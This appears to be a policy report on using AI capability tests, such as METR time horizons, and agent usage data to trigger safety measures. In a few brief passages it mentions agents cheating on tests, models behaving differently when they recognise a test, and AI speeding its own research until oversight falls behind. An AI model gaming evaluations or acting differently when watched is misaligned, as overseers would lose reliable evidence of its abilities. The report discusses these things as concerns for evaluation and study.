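Models did worse on the tasks that required judgment. They fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can narrowly pass the bar without being useful. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the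 bar", so the models had improved either way.

Part of the gap probably comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and mathematics. Companies can therefore train most easily on the kinds of task that computer-scored tests use, so these tests tend to overstate what models can do. The older tasks had this bias too. Kwa and colleagues rated theirs on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or a need for coordination. Success fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra feature, and no task had more than eight of them. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

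How much this matters depends on the harm. Models do best when feedback is clear, and an attacker's agent gets clear feedback because a program that breaks into a computer either works or does not. An agent that runs a research programme on its own needs more judgment, and for that kind of work the November results are less alarming than the time horizon. They are also harder to extrapolate from, since Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

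### From a result to a trigger

A capability threshold describes an ability, so a company still has to decide which test results would show that a model has it. For misuse, companies usually combine several kinds of test. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its safety tests, Anthropic assessed biological weapons risk with automated tests, probing by experts, and trials of how much the model helps people with tasks such as writing virology protocols. It assessed autonomy separately, partly with the long research tasks described above.

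Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on the pace and cause of AI progress, not on a test score. The concern is that AI could speed up its own development until safeguards and oversight fall behind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions in the company's July 2026 policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing the research, and not simply more computing power or other inputs.

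This threshold is closer to the actual concern than a time horizon is, but it is harder for outsiders to check. The evidence is inside the company, and someone has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator could hardly base a trigger on evidence it cannot see. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

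The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the rate has doubled. Other companies create the kind of buffer Karnofsky describes with an alert threshold, a lower level that triggers preparations. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework set its alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The right gap between the two levels therefore depends on how often the company tests and how long its safeguards take to build.

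Suppose a company wants new safeguards in place before any of its agents has a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. The safeguards take six months to build, and the company tests every three months. An agent could pass the alert threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so up to nine months could go by before the safeguards are ready. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 5.7-fold in that time, so the alert threshold can be no higher than about 28 hours. If the test might underestimate the horizon by half, the threshold drops to about 14 hours.

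In the spring of 2026, METR's tasks could not have supported a 28-hour threshold, because its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. A 14-hour threshold was just within range, and Claude Mythos Preview would have triggered it. Because an alert threshold is set at a lower level of ability, it can keep a saturating test useful for a while. This works only as long as the assumed growth rate holds, and a sudden jump in ability between two models could use up the whole margin at once.

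The same calculation applies to rules about retesting. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts gains in efficiency. It also required tests every three months, because better tools and further training can make a finished model more capable. Horizons grew by about 35 percent in three months when they doubled every seven months, but they grow by about 78 percent at the current rate. A company that kept the same schedule would therefore need a wider margin.

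### How early the warning comes

A capability test can produce results before a model is released, while the developer can still change the release in response. METR (2025), for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and published a time horizon for it that month.

In other cases, most of the delay comes from work other than running the test. The 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review suspected cheating. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. At the current rate of growth, two weeks adds only about 9 percent to the horizon of the best models, so this delay alone does little harm.

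Publication can take much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR published its estimate on 4 February. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result on 8 May. If the delay was two months, the best models' time horizons would have grown by almost half in that time. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. A developer that learns the result privately can act on it sooner, but governments and customers have to wait for publication.

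Some models get no published time-horizon estimate. METR has limited staff and does not promise to cover every important release. Its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. A government that tied a rule to METR's published horizons would have had no signal for any of the three.

Even a test finished before release may come too late for the risk from AI research. Developers can use a model for their own research as soon as it works, months before customers see it. A warning about that risk has to come before internal use, so developers have to test the model during training or, at the latest, when training ends.

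The slowest part is building new tests. METR said in January 2026 that it was prioritising evaluations for very strong models, but its update with much longer tasks appeared almost ten months later. At the reported rate, horizons would have grown more than sixfold in that time. Lee explains why such work is slow. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the four working weeks it would take. The best models' horizons would grow by about a fifth in those four weeks.

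## Extrapolating from test scores to risk

New tests take so long to build that companies and governments often have to judge risk from the results they already have. Estimating risk from a test score means assuming that later models will continue the trend, that success on tidy test tasks carries over to ordinary work, and that an agent able to do harm will end up doing it. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, time horizons could keep doubling at the same rate while agents remained poor at messy work. Even if agents became good at messy work, effective defences could keep the losses small.

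### From today's models to later ones

The doubling of time horizons is an observed pattern that no established theory explains. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to puzzles that combine mathematics and programming. Horizons described the results well but did not explain what caused them. The logistic curve is a convenient shape, but it does not represent how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems.

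In October 2026 Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian and Nguyen let the line bend, and their version better predicted results on held-out tasks. The change mattered most for older models with horizons of a few minutes, and some of those horizon estimates moved outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. But the data stop at 30-hour tasks, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same line. If difficulty rises as little between week-long and month-long tasks as it does between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, a modest improvement would take agents from a week to a month. Agents could instead stay near a week for a long time if difficulty rises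 steeply in that range.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to expect the easier case. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long software project can usually be split into smaller pieces. Agents that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might therefore handle far longer projects, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need.

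Even if the trend continues unchanged, it gives only a rough date, because estimates of today's horizons could be too high or too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found. Suppose a company wants to know when agents will reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The best agents are at about 40 hours, so they need log₂(167/40) = 2.06 more doublings. That takes 7.4 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 14.4 months if they double every seven. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error that large would make the date earlier or later by 4.3 months at the faster rate and 8.4 months at the slower one. The table counts from 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest results.

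| Doubling time | If today's horizon is 40 hours | If it is really 92 hours | If it is really 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | May 2027 | October 2028 |

The error is more than half as long as the warning. A safeguard that takes six months to build would be ready in time in five of the six cases, though only just in one of them. In the other case, it would be about three months late.

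A company can avoid part of this problem by setting its trigger at a measured score. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, the error affects the score and the threshold equally and cancels out. But the company still has to decide which score corresponds to a dangerous level of real ability, and the factor of 2.3 affects that decision.

A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time, the largest ErnestScribbler found, moves the date by only about three weeks. Which growth rate holds in the future matters much more. METR describes its trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four reasonable statistical models to the data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

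Growth could speed up if AI is accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the central estimate in METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic had capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Choosing a different measure can also make growth look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

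### How earlier forecasts fared

Extrapolation can underestimate how fast AI will improve, though people often criticise it for exaggerating what AI will do. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest AI time horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60 percent chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40.

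By 5 March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only half of what she had forecast, but ten months of the year remained. The model had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. She now guessed that by the end of the year agents would pass 100 hours on tasks like METR's.

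METR's November figure of about a working week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, her January median was less than three months behind the November figure, and her March guess was almost five months ahead. These errors are large compared with the seven months of warning in the example above, though they would be small in a forecast of the distant future.

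Confusion about units can cause larger errors than that. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, started from the same 12-hour estimate. Assuming a seven-month doubling time, it projected that agents would manage tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. These dates fit the trend only if a week means all 168 hours. METR counts working hours, and on that basis the same trend reaches a 40-hour week in early 2027. Agents got there about three months sooner. A policymaker who read "week-long" as a working week would have expected this milestone at least a year too late.

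The explainer advises policymakers to watch how fast the horizon is growing more than the latest estimate, on the grounds that it hardly matters whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That is sensible for planning over several years, but if safeguards are triggered at 14 hours, the difference between 12 and 16 determines whether they start.

### From tidy tasks to ordinary work

METR scores its tasks with a program, and programs miss faults that people would not accept. In March 2026 METR compared human judgment with the automatic tests used in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in public software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

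A discount of that size changes the meaning of a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all passing solutions at every task length, an agent that passed every short task would still succeed only half the time, so it would have no useful 50 percent horizon. But the maintainers' standard is irrelevant to some harms. A thief who wants a program that copies passwords doesn't care whether the code is tidy or maintainable.

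METR also ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether AI helps experienced open-source developers with their real work. The tools slowed them down by 19 percent, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work. The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour, so many people would have expected a clear benefit. The developers were also bad at judging how much AI had helped them, as the host points out in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher.

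The result did not hold for newer models. In February 2026 METR reported that they speed developers up meaningfully, but it could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to do that work without it. The raw data therefore probably understate the benefit. Others now run several agents on different tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a less useful measure of the speedup. METR is changing the study's design and exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' records.

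The trial and its update show that the gap between tests and ordinary work was large in early 2025 and shrank within about a year. A trigger tied to measured productivity would have fired months after one tied to a one-hour horizon. Horizons alone are not enough to calculate productivity. METR explains that the calculation also requires knowing how long a person takes on a task of a given length when their AI assistant has a given horizon, and that measuring this requires much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

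AI companies have begun to publish data of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). A 46 percent success rate suggests a real-work horizon of two or three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that METR found on its own tasks. The two figures may not describe the same model, but according to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

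Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80 percent reliability. METR had not tested all the models, so he estimated their METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed on real work and 41 times the one Google observed. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents were 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If that continues, METR's curve will also be a poor guide to how fast agents improve at ordinary work, although this evidence covers only four months at one company.

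Naam discusses three objections: that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap. Suppose nobody could complete 15 percent of the tasks that employees assign, perhaps because the instructions are contradictory. To succeed 80 percent of the time overall, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the possible ones. On a success curve like that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this would cut the 80 percent horizon to a quarter of its length. Correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to about eightfold. But impossible tasks would explain the slow growth only if they had become more common.

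### The dispute over METR's graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that one can learn almost nothing from time horizons about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. No model in METR's original study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks that should have been the headline result.

Most of Witkin's criticism concerns the times METR recorded for humans. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so the others earned more by working slowly. METR's researchers watched 50 recordings and found that people doing short tasks spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also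 estimated that almost two thirds of the tasks in METR's main set might have at least partly leaked into the models' training data.

Later analyses suggest that leaked tasks are a minor problem. By METR's count, only 34 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set are public, and leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped sharply, but almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks of a kind the model is generally good at. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

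When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14 percent, though Witkin had expected that uncertainty to be enormous. Also counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average ignores, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so leaving them out had made AI look weaker. METR found another flaw that makes AI look stronger. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times METR overestimated, and correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from zero to 60 percent is possible. None of these corrections helps if nearly all the testers were slow for the same reason, such as not knowing the project.

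Readers who defended the graph replied that a shared error of that kind would leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin answers that the error probably grows with the length of the task. Everyone takes about the same time on a very short task, but the right expert might finish a long one much faster than METR's testers did.

Suppose a one-minute task really takes a minute, but the right expert would finish an eight-hour task in two hours. By a rough calculation, the two tasks would then be 6.9 doublings apart instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.6. On METR's own software, its staff were at most 18 times as fast as contractors. If experts had that advantage on eight-hour tasks, the doubling time would become 6.8 months, and agents would need 14 months instead of seven to get from a working week to a working month. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder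 tasks to stronger testers, which could have the opposite effect by making those tasks look shorter than they are. He could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

The graph's defenders also point out that METR found similar growth in other fields, such as mathematics, science and autonomous driving. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin objected that these studies share the original's weaknesses. He said that many of their estimates of how long the tasks take humans are guesses, and that AI companies train hard for all of the benchmarks, so agreement between them proves little. His objection is fair, but it does not explain why agents have since moved from tasks of a few hours to tasks of a week, including tasks that METR added after his article appeared. Another reader argued that the graph clearly contains some information and asked Witkin for concrete predictions about where it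 would fail.

Witkin has good reason to warn against reading a time horizon as the amount of real work an agent can replace, and OpenAI's figures support him. But he goes too far in dismissing the graph altogether. His criticism is a reason to set a trigger's threshold by comparing models on the same tasks rather than by picking an alarming number of hours.

### What a score leaves out

Even a perfect measure of what agents can do at work would not measure the harm they cause, because harm also depends on who intends it, whether those people can get access to an agent, what permissions the agent has and what defences it meets.

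Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 criminals each want to use an agent for one break-in. One in ten gets past the provider's account checks and the model's refusals. The agent succeeds half the time in a test without defenders, and real defences stop 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected number of break-ins is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5. An agent that always succeeded in the test would raise that to five. With the original agent, there would be 25 break-ins if all 1,000 criminals had access, as they might if the developer published the model's weights. There would also be 25 if access stayed at one in ten but defences stopped only half of the attacks.

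A score is therefore most informative when it is low. An agent that never succeeds causes no break-ins, no matter how many criminals can use it. Once it succeeds half the time, further improvement can at most double the harm in this example, while changes in access or defences can multiply it by ten. In practice, though, a better agent attracts more criminals and may defeat defences that stopped its predecessor, so a small rise in the score can accompany a large rise in harm.

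Test conditions also differ from those an attacker would face. METR's tasks involve no opponents, their settings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and a single mistake seldom matters. On a real network, a mistake can alert a defender. If an attack takes 20 steps, and each step has a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who stops the attack, only 36 percent of attacks go unnoticed. An agent that succeeds in half of its test runs would then succeed in 18 percent of real attacks, though a criminal could still try many companies.

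When the danger comes from the agent itself, METR distinguishes what a model can do from what it is likely to do, and is exploring ways to test whether models would take catastrophic actions in practice. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's possible remedies include highly realistic simulations, which may not be feasible, and ways for companies to track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use.

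Companies therefore combine test scores with other evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse using threat modelling as well as tests of dangerous abilities. It also covers safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and a trusted access programme. Each addresses something the score omits, but someone still has to estimate how well they work together, usually with much weaker data than the tests provide.

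The gap between a high test score and actual harm is wider for some risks than for others. In the AXRP interview, David Rein says METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the dangers that most concern it depend on those abilities. The gap is narrowest for AI research inside a developer, because the company wants the agent to do the work, already has access to it, grants it the permissions it needs and has no reason to block it. The main remaining doubt, which OpenAI's internal figures raise, is whether success on test tasks carries over to real research. The gap is much wider for fraud, because the agent must also reach a criminal, get access to a victim's money and escape the bank's checks.

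## Usage data on deployed agents

Usage data can show some things that test scores don't, such as which tools people connect to their agents and how closely they supervise the work. Two studies from early 2026 used different sources of this data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the company's records of what its customers' agents did. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks the tools that developers publish for agents built on any company's models. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

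### Agents in Anthropic's records

The Anthropic researchers used two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, which other businesses use to build Claude models into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link one call to the next, so they could not see which task an action belonged to. The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers could follow whole sessions there, but nearly all of them involved software.

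The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

For the API sample, a Claude model read each call in context and judged how risky and independent the action was. About 73 percent of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

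The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When the researchers checked the model's judgments, it was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes misclassified calls without a human as having one. At least 27 percent of calls therefore ran without a human. Humans were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws.

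### What an average hides

A trigger set on the median turn would not have fired while the longest turns nearly doubled in length. A trigger set on the mean would have been little better, because if every turn in the longest 0.1% of turns had grown by 20 minutes, the mean would have risen by 1.2 seconds, far less than the median's ordinary fluctuation.

New users can even lower the share of sessions that run without approvals while the number of such sessions rises. Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions use it in more than 40 percent. Suppose experienced users run 1,000 sessions, 400 of them without approvals, and newcomers add another 1,000, 200 of them without approvals. The share falls from 40 to 30 percent, while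 the number rises from 400 to 600.

Something similar may have happened in early 2026. The 99.9th percentile fell to about 42 minutes after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that new users were part of the reason, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of turns doubled too, about 2,000 turns now ran longer than 42 minutes for every 1,000 that used to run longer than 45, yet a trigger based on the percentile would have registered a decline.

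Separate averages also cannot show whether the worrying features occur together. In the sample, about 8,000 calls were irreversible and at least 270,000 had no human involved. If the two features were unrelated, about 2,200 calls would have had both, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to all 8,000. Anthropic plotted risk against autonomy for groups of similar actions and found few groups that scored high on both. But each group's scores are averages, so they could hide individual actions that were high on both.

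A risk can also look smaller when measured as a share of tool calls than as a share of tasks. *AgentLogs* (2026), a public dataset of agents working on the code-hosting site GitHub, records an average of 46 tool calls per session. If 0.8 percent of calls were irreversible and they were spread randomly across sessions, 31 percent of 46-call sessions would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of sessions would be lower, but still well above 0.8 percent.

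A more useful trigger would count the events that matter, such as irreversible actions taken each week without human approval. As use grows, both this count and the expected harm rise, even if the rate per use stays flat.

### The tools people give their agents

Stein studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. A developer publishes a small program called a server, which offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the standard. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers, mostly from GitHub, and narrowed them to 19,388 genuine ones with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

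He then had a Claude model sort the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81 percent of the time. Classification errors at a steady rate would make a trend harder to detect but would not create one.

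Action tools' share of use rose from 27 percent to 65 percent in 16 months. Among tools published by registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 percent. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Action tools made up only 36 percent of the tools developers had published, so the supply of tools does not fully explain the rise.

Stein measures use by downloads, and he could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. He also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 15 tools that act and five that read, someone who installs it just to read web pages adds 15 uses to the action total. A few popular servers with many action tools could therefore account for a good part of the shift. The data still show that people increasingly install software that lets agents act,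 but not that actions make up 65 percent of what agents do.

A share also doesn't measure volume, which changed far more. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. They doubled roughly every 1.7 months, slightly faster than the two-month doubling assumed in the earlier example of a slow response. But downloads started from a very low base, and one developer may install the same server many times on new virtual machines, so the number of people relying on agents probably grew more slowly.

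As part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, Stein also tracked tools for making payments, a use that could do direct harm. The number of servers with these tools increased from 47 to 1,578 over the same 13 months, and many of the newer ones handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse. This 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold increase in public tools as a whole, so it is weak evidence of a special rush into finance. The absolute number may matter more to a regulator, because each server gives agents another way to move money.

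### Deployment overhang

The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic's researchers would have expected jumps if the models' abilities were the only limit. They concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap the researchers call a deployment overhang. Data from Anthropic's own staff gave this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

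Nobody has measured the gap between what agents can do and what they are used for. METR's time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 can't be compared directly with the 99.9th percentile running time of 42 minutes, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. If an agent did a five-hour task in 40 minutes, there would be no gap.

Users may also have good reasons to hold back. People who interrupted Claude most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases). OpenAI's agents have had only modest success on the company's own research tasks, which suggests that such caution is often sensible. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of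 them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all earn more when customers hand over more work.

Both sides of the dispute over triggers can use the overhang. Those who want intervention to follow deployment evidence can argue that a capable model does not immediately become a dangerous deployment, because people extend trust gradually. This slows the growth of exposure and leaves time to see what goes wrong. Experienced users also keep watching. They interrupt Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions, although they may be attempting harder tasks.

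Those who favour precaution see the same gap as a latent risk that people could quickly make real. A company could turn on automatic approval for all its staff in an afternoon. If 20 percent of their sessions had been running without approvals, the number of such sessions would rise fivefold at once. The same increase would take more than four months if use doubled every two months. Capability tests would give no warning, because no new model would have been released. An attentive user can interrupt an agent but cannot recall an email it has already sent.

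The argument for acting on early warnings is stronger where one administrator sets permissions for many people, and the argument for waiting for strong evidence is stronger where each user decides alone. In either case, the provider can often see when users let agents do more without approval, because its own logs record approval settings. A provider could increase monitoring when automatic approval jumps suddenly at any one customer, and a false alarm would do little harm.

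Newer data shows that the kind of work can change as well as the amount of supervision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude also made most of the decisions about what to do.

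Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running it for others, rose from 14 to 21 percent. Turn length would not show this shift, which matters because a mistake in a running system can reach customers immediately, whereas one in draft code usually has to get past a review before it hurts anyone.

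### How early usage data can come

Usage data can appear before most people are able to use a tool, although someone has to use it first. In an example from Stein, an enthusiast published an unofficial MCP server on 5 December 2024 that connected agents to Google Calendar. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude app four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

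That would be a valuable warning if it happened regularly, but a single case chosen in hindsight cannot show how strong the signal is. Developers published more than 177,000 tools in the period, and many of them will never reach a mass market. Measuring the signal's strength would require counting how many public tools went on to spread and how many did not. Download counts help to separate the two groups, because a tool that thousands of developers install is more likely to spread than one that nobody installs.

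Meta's personal agent, Muse, left much less time to act. In October 2026, CNA reported Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. At an even pace, Muse would have passed one million accounts in under five days and ten million less than six weeks later. A regulator that waited for one million users before starting on a safeguard that took six months to build would have been far too late. An account, like a download, doesn't prove regular use, but it is enough for someone to connect their email or payment details to an agent.

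Muse also reached people in a way that Stein's method hardly covers. He counts servers that developers download from two public registries and excludes ready-made connections that people switch on inside a chatbot. When a large company builds the tools into its own product, there may be no download for him to count.

So public tools can give months of notice that agents will soon do a new kind of task, but little notice of how quickly millions of people will let them do it. The useful time to act on a large consumer launch is before it, when the company decides how many people to admit and what the agent may do for them. Meta could see its own account numbers every day, while outsiders had to wait for an announcement. Published studies take even longer. Anthropic's second study came out in June with data that ended in April, a delay about as long as Muse took to reach 10 million.

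Surveys can look ahead by asking about plans. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of American firms were using AI in a business function around the end of 2025, and that the share was expected to reach 22 percent six months later. By early May 2026 the rate was 19.8 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Slightly less than half of the expected increase had occurred, with some of the six months remaining. These figures cover AI in general rather than agents, but they suggest that plans are a usable early signal, though adoption may lag somewhat behind them.

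### Surveys and the meaning of "agent"

A trigger could also depend on how many firms use agents, but survey estimates of that number can change with the wording of the question. The U.S. Census Bureau's survey covers AI in general. It used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began asking about use "in any business function", which would include drafting emails. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the new wording raised the measured adoption rate. A trigger tied to the old series could have fired because of the change in wording.

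Adoption figures depend even more on who answers and how statisticians weight the answers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two surveys from late 2025 that put AI adoption by American firms at 18 percent and 78 percent. The first counts every firm equally, while the second gives more weight to firms with more employees, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Weighting the first survey in the same way raises its figure to 32 percent, which explains less than a quarter of the 60-point difference. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, while an earlier survey of senior executives found 71 percent. ONS explains that executives take a broad view of whether any part of the firm uses AI, and that larger firms report more use. Only 10 percent of the firms using AI said they used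 it extensively.

Figures on agent use come mostly from consultancies and vendors, and the definitions are looser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Hipolito (2025), in *Survey finds slow adoption of autonomous AI agents in enterprises*, reports that only 15 percent of IT leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes a 2026 survey in which about two in ten organisations were scaling up coding agents.

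Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* offers the most direct comparison because it uses two definitions of an agent with the same 740 executives at large companies. Just over half said they had agents in live use, but fewer than half of those had deployed anything that met a stricter definition requiring autonomy. Sinequa sells software in this market, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

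| Source | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | At least experimenting with agents | 62% |
| Sinequa, companies' own account | Agents in live use | 51% |
| Sinequa, stricter definition | "True" agents deployed | 24% |
| IDM | Scaling up coding agents | About 20% |
| Gartner, in Hipolito | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |

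If a rule took effect once half of large companies used agents, it would already apply under Sinequa's first measure, but adoption under the second would be less than halfway to the threshold. Strict definitions can also leave out dangerous agents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which looks for AI use in companies' annual reports, excludes copilots, standard workflow automation and any AI that helps a person make a decision. This keeps marketing language out of the count, but it would also exclude a payments agent whose human supervisor approves everything without reading it, and that agent could do as much damage as an unsupervised one. Asking what an agent may do without approval would give a regulator more useful information than asking whether a company has an agent.

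Early surveys may have missed agents simply because few firms had any. Technopolis Group helped survey 3,500 British businesses for the government between February and May 2025. Only 16 percent used any AI, and agents were the least common type. The sample therefore included about 560 firms that used AI and perhaps a few dozen that used agents, too few to show much about the riskiest deployments.

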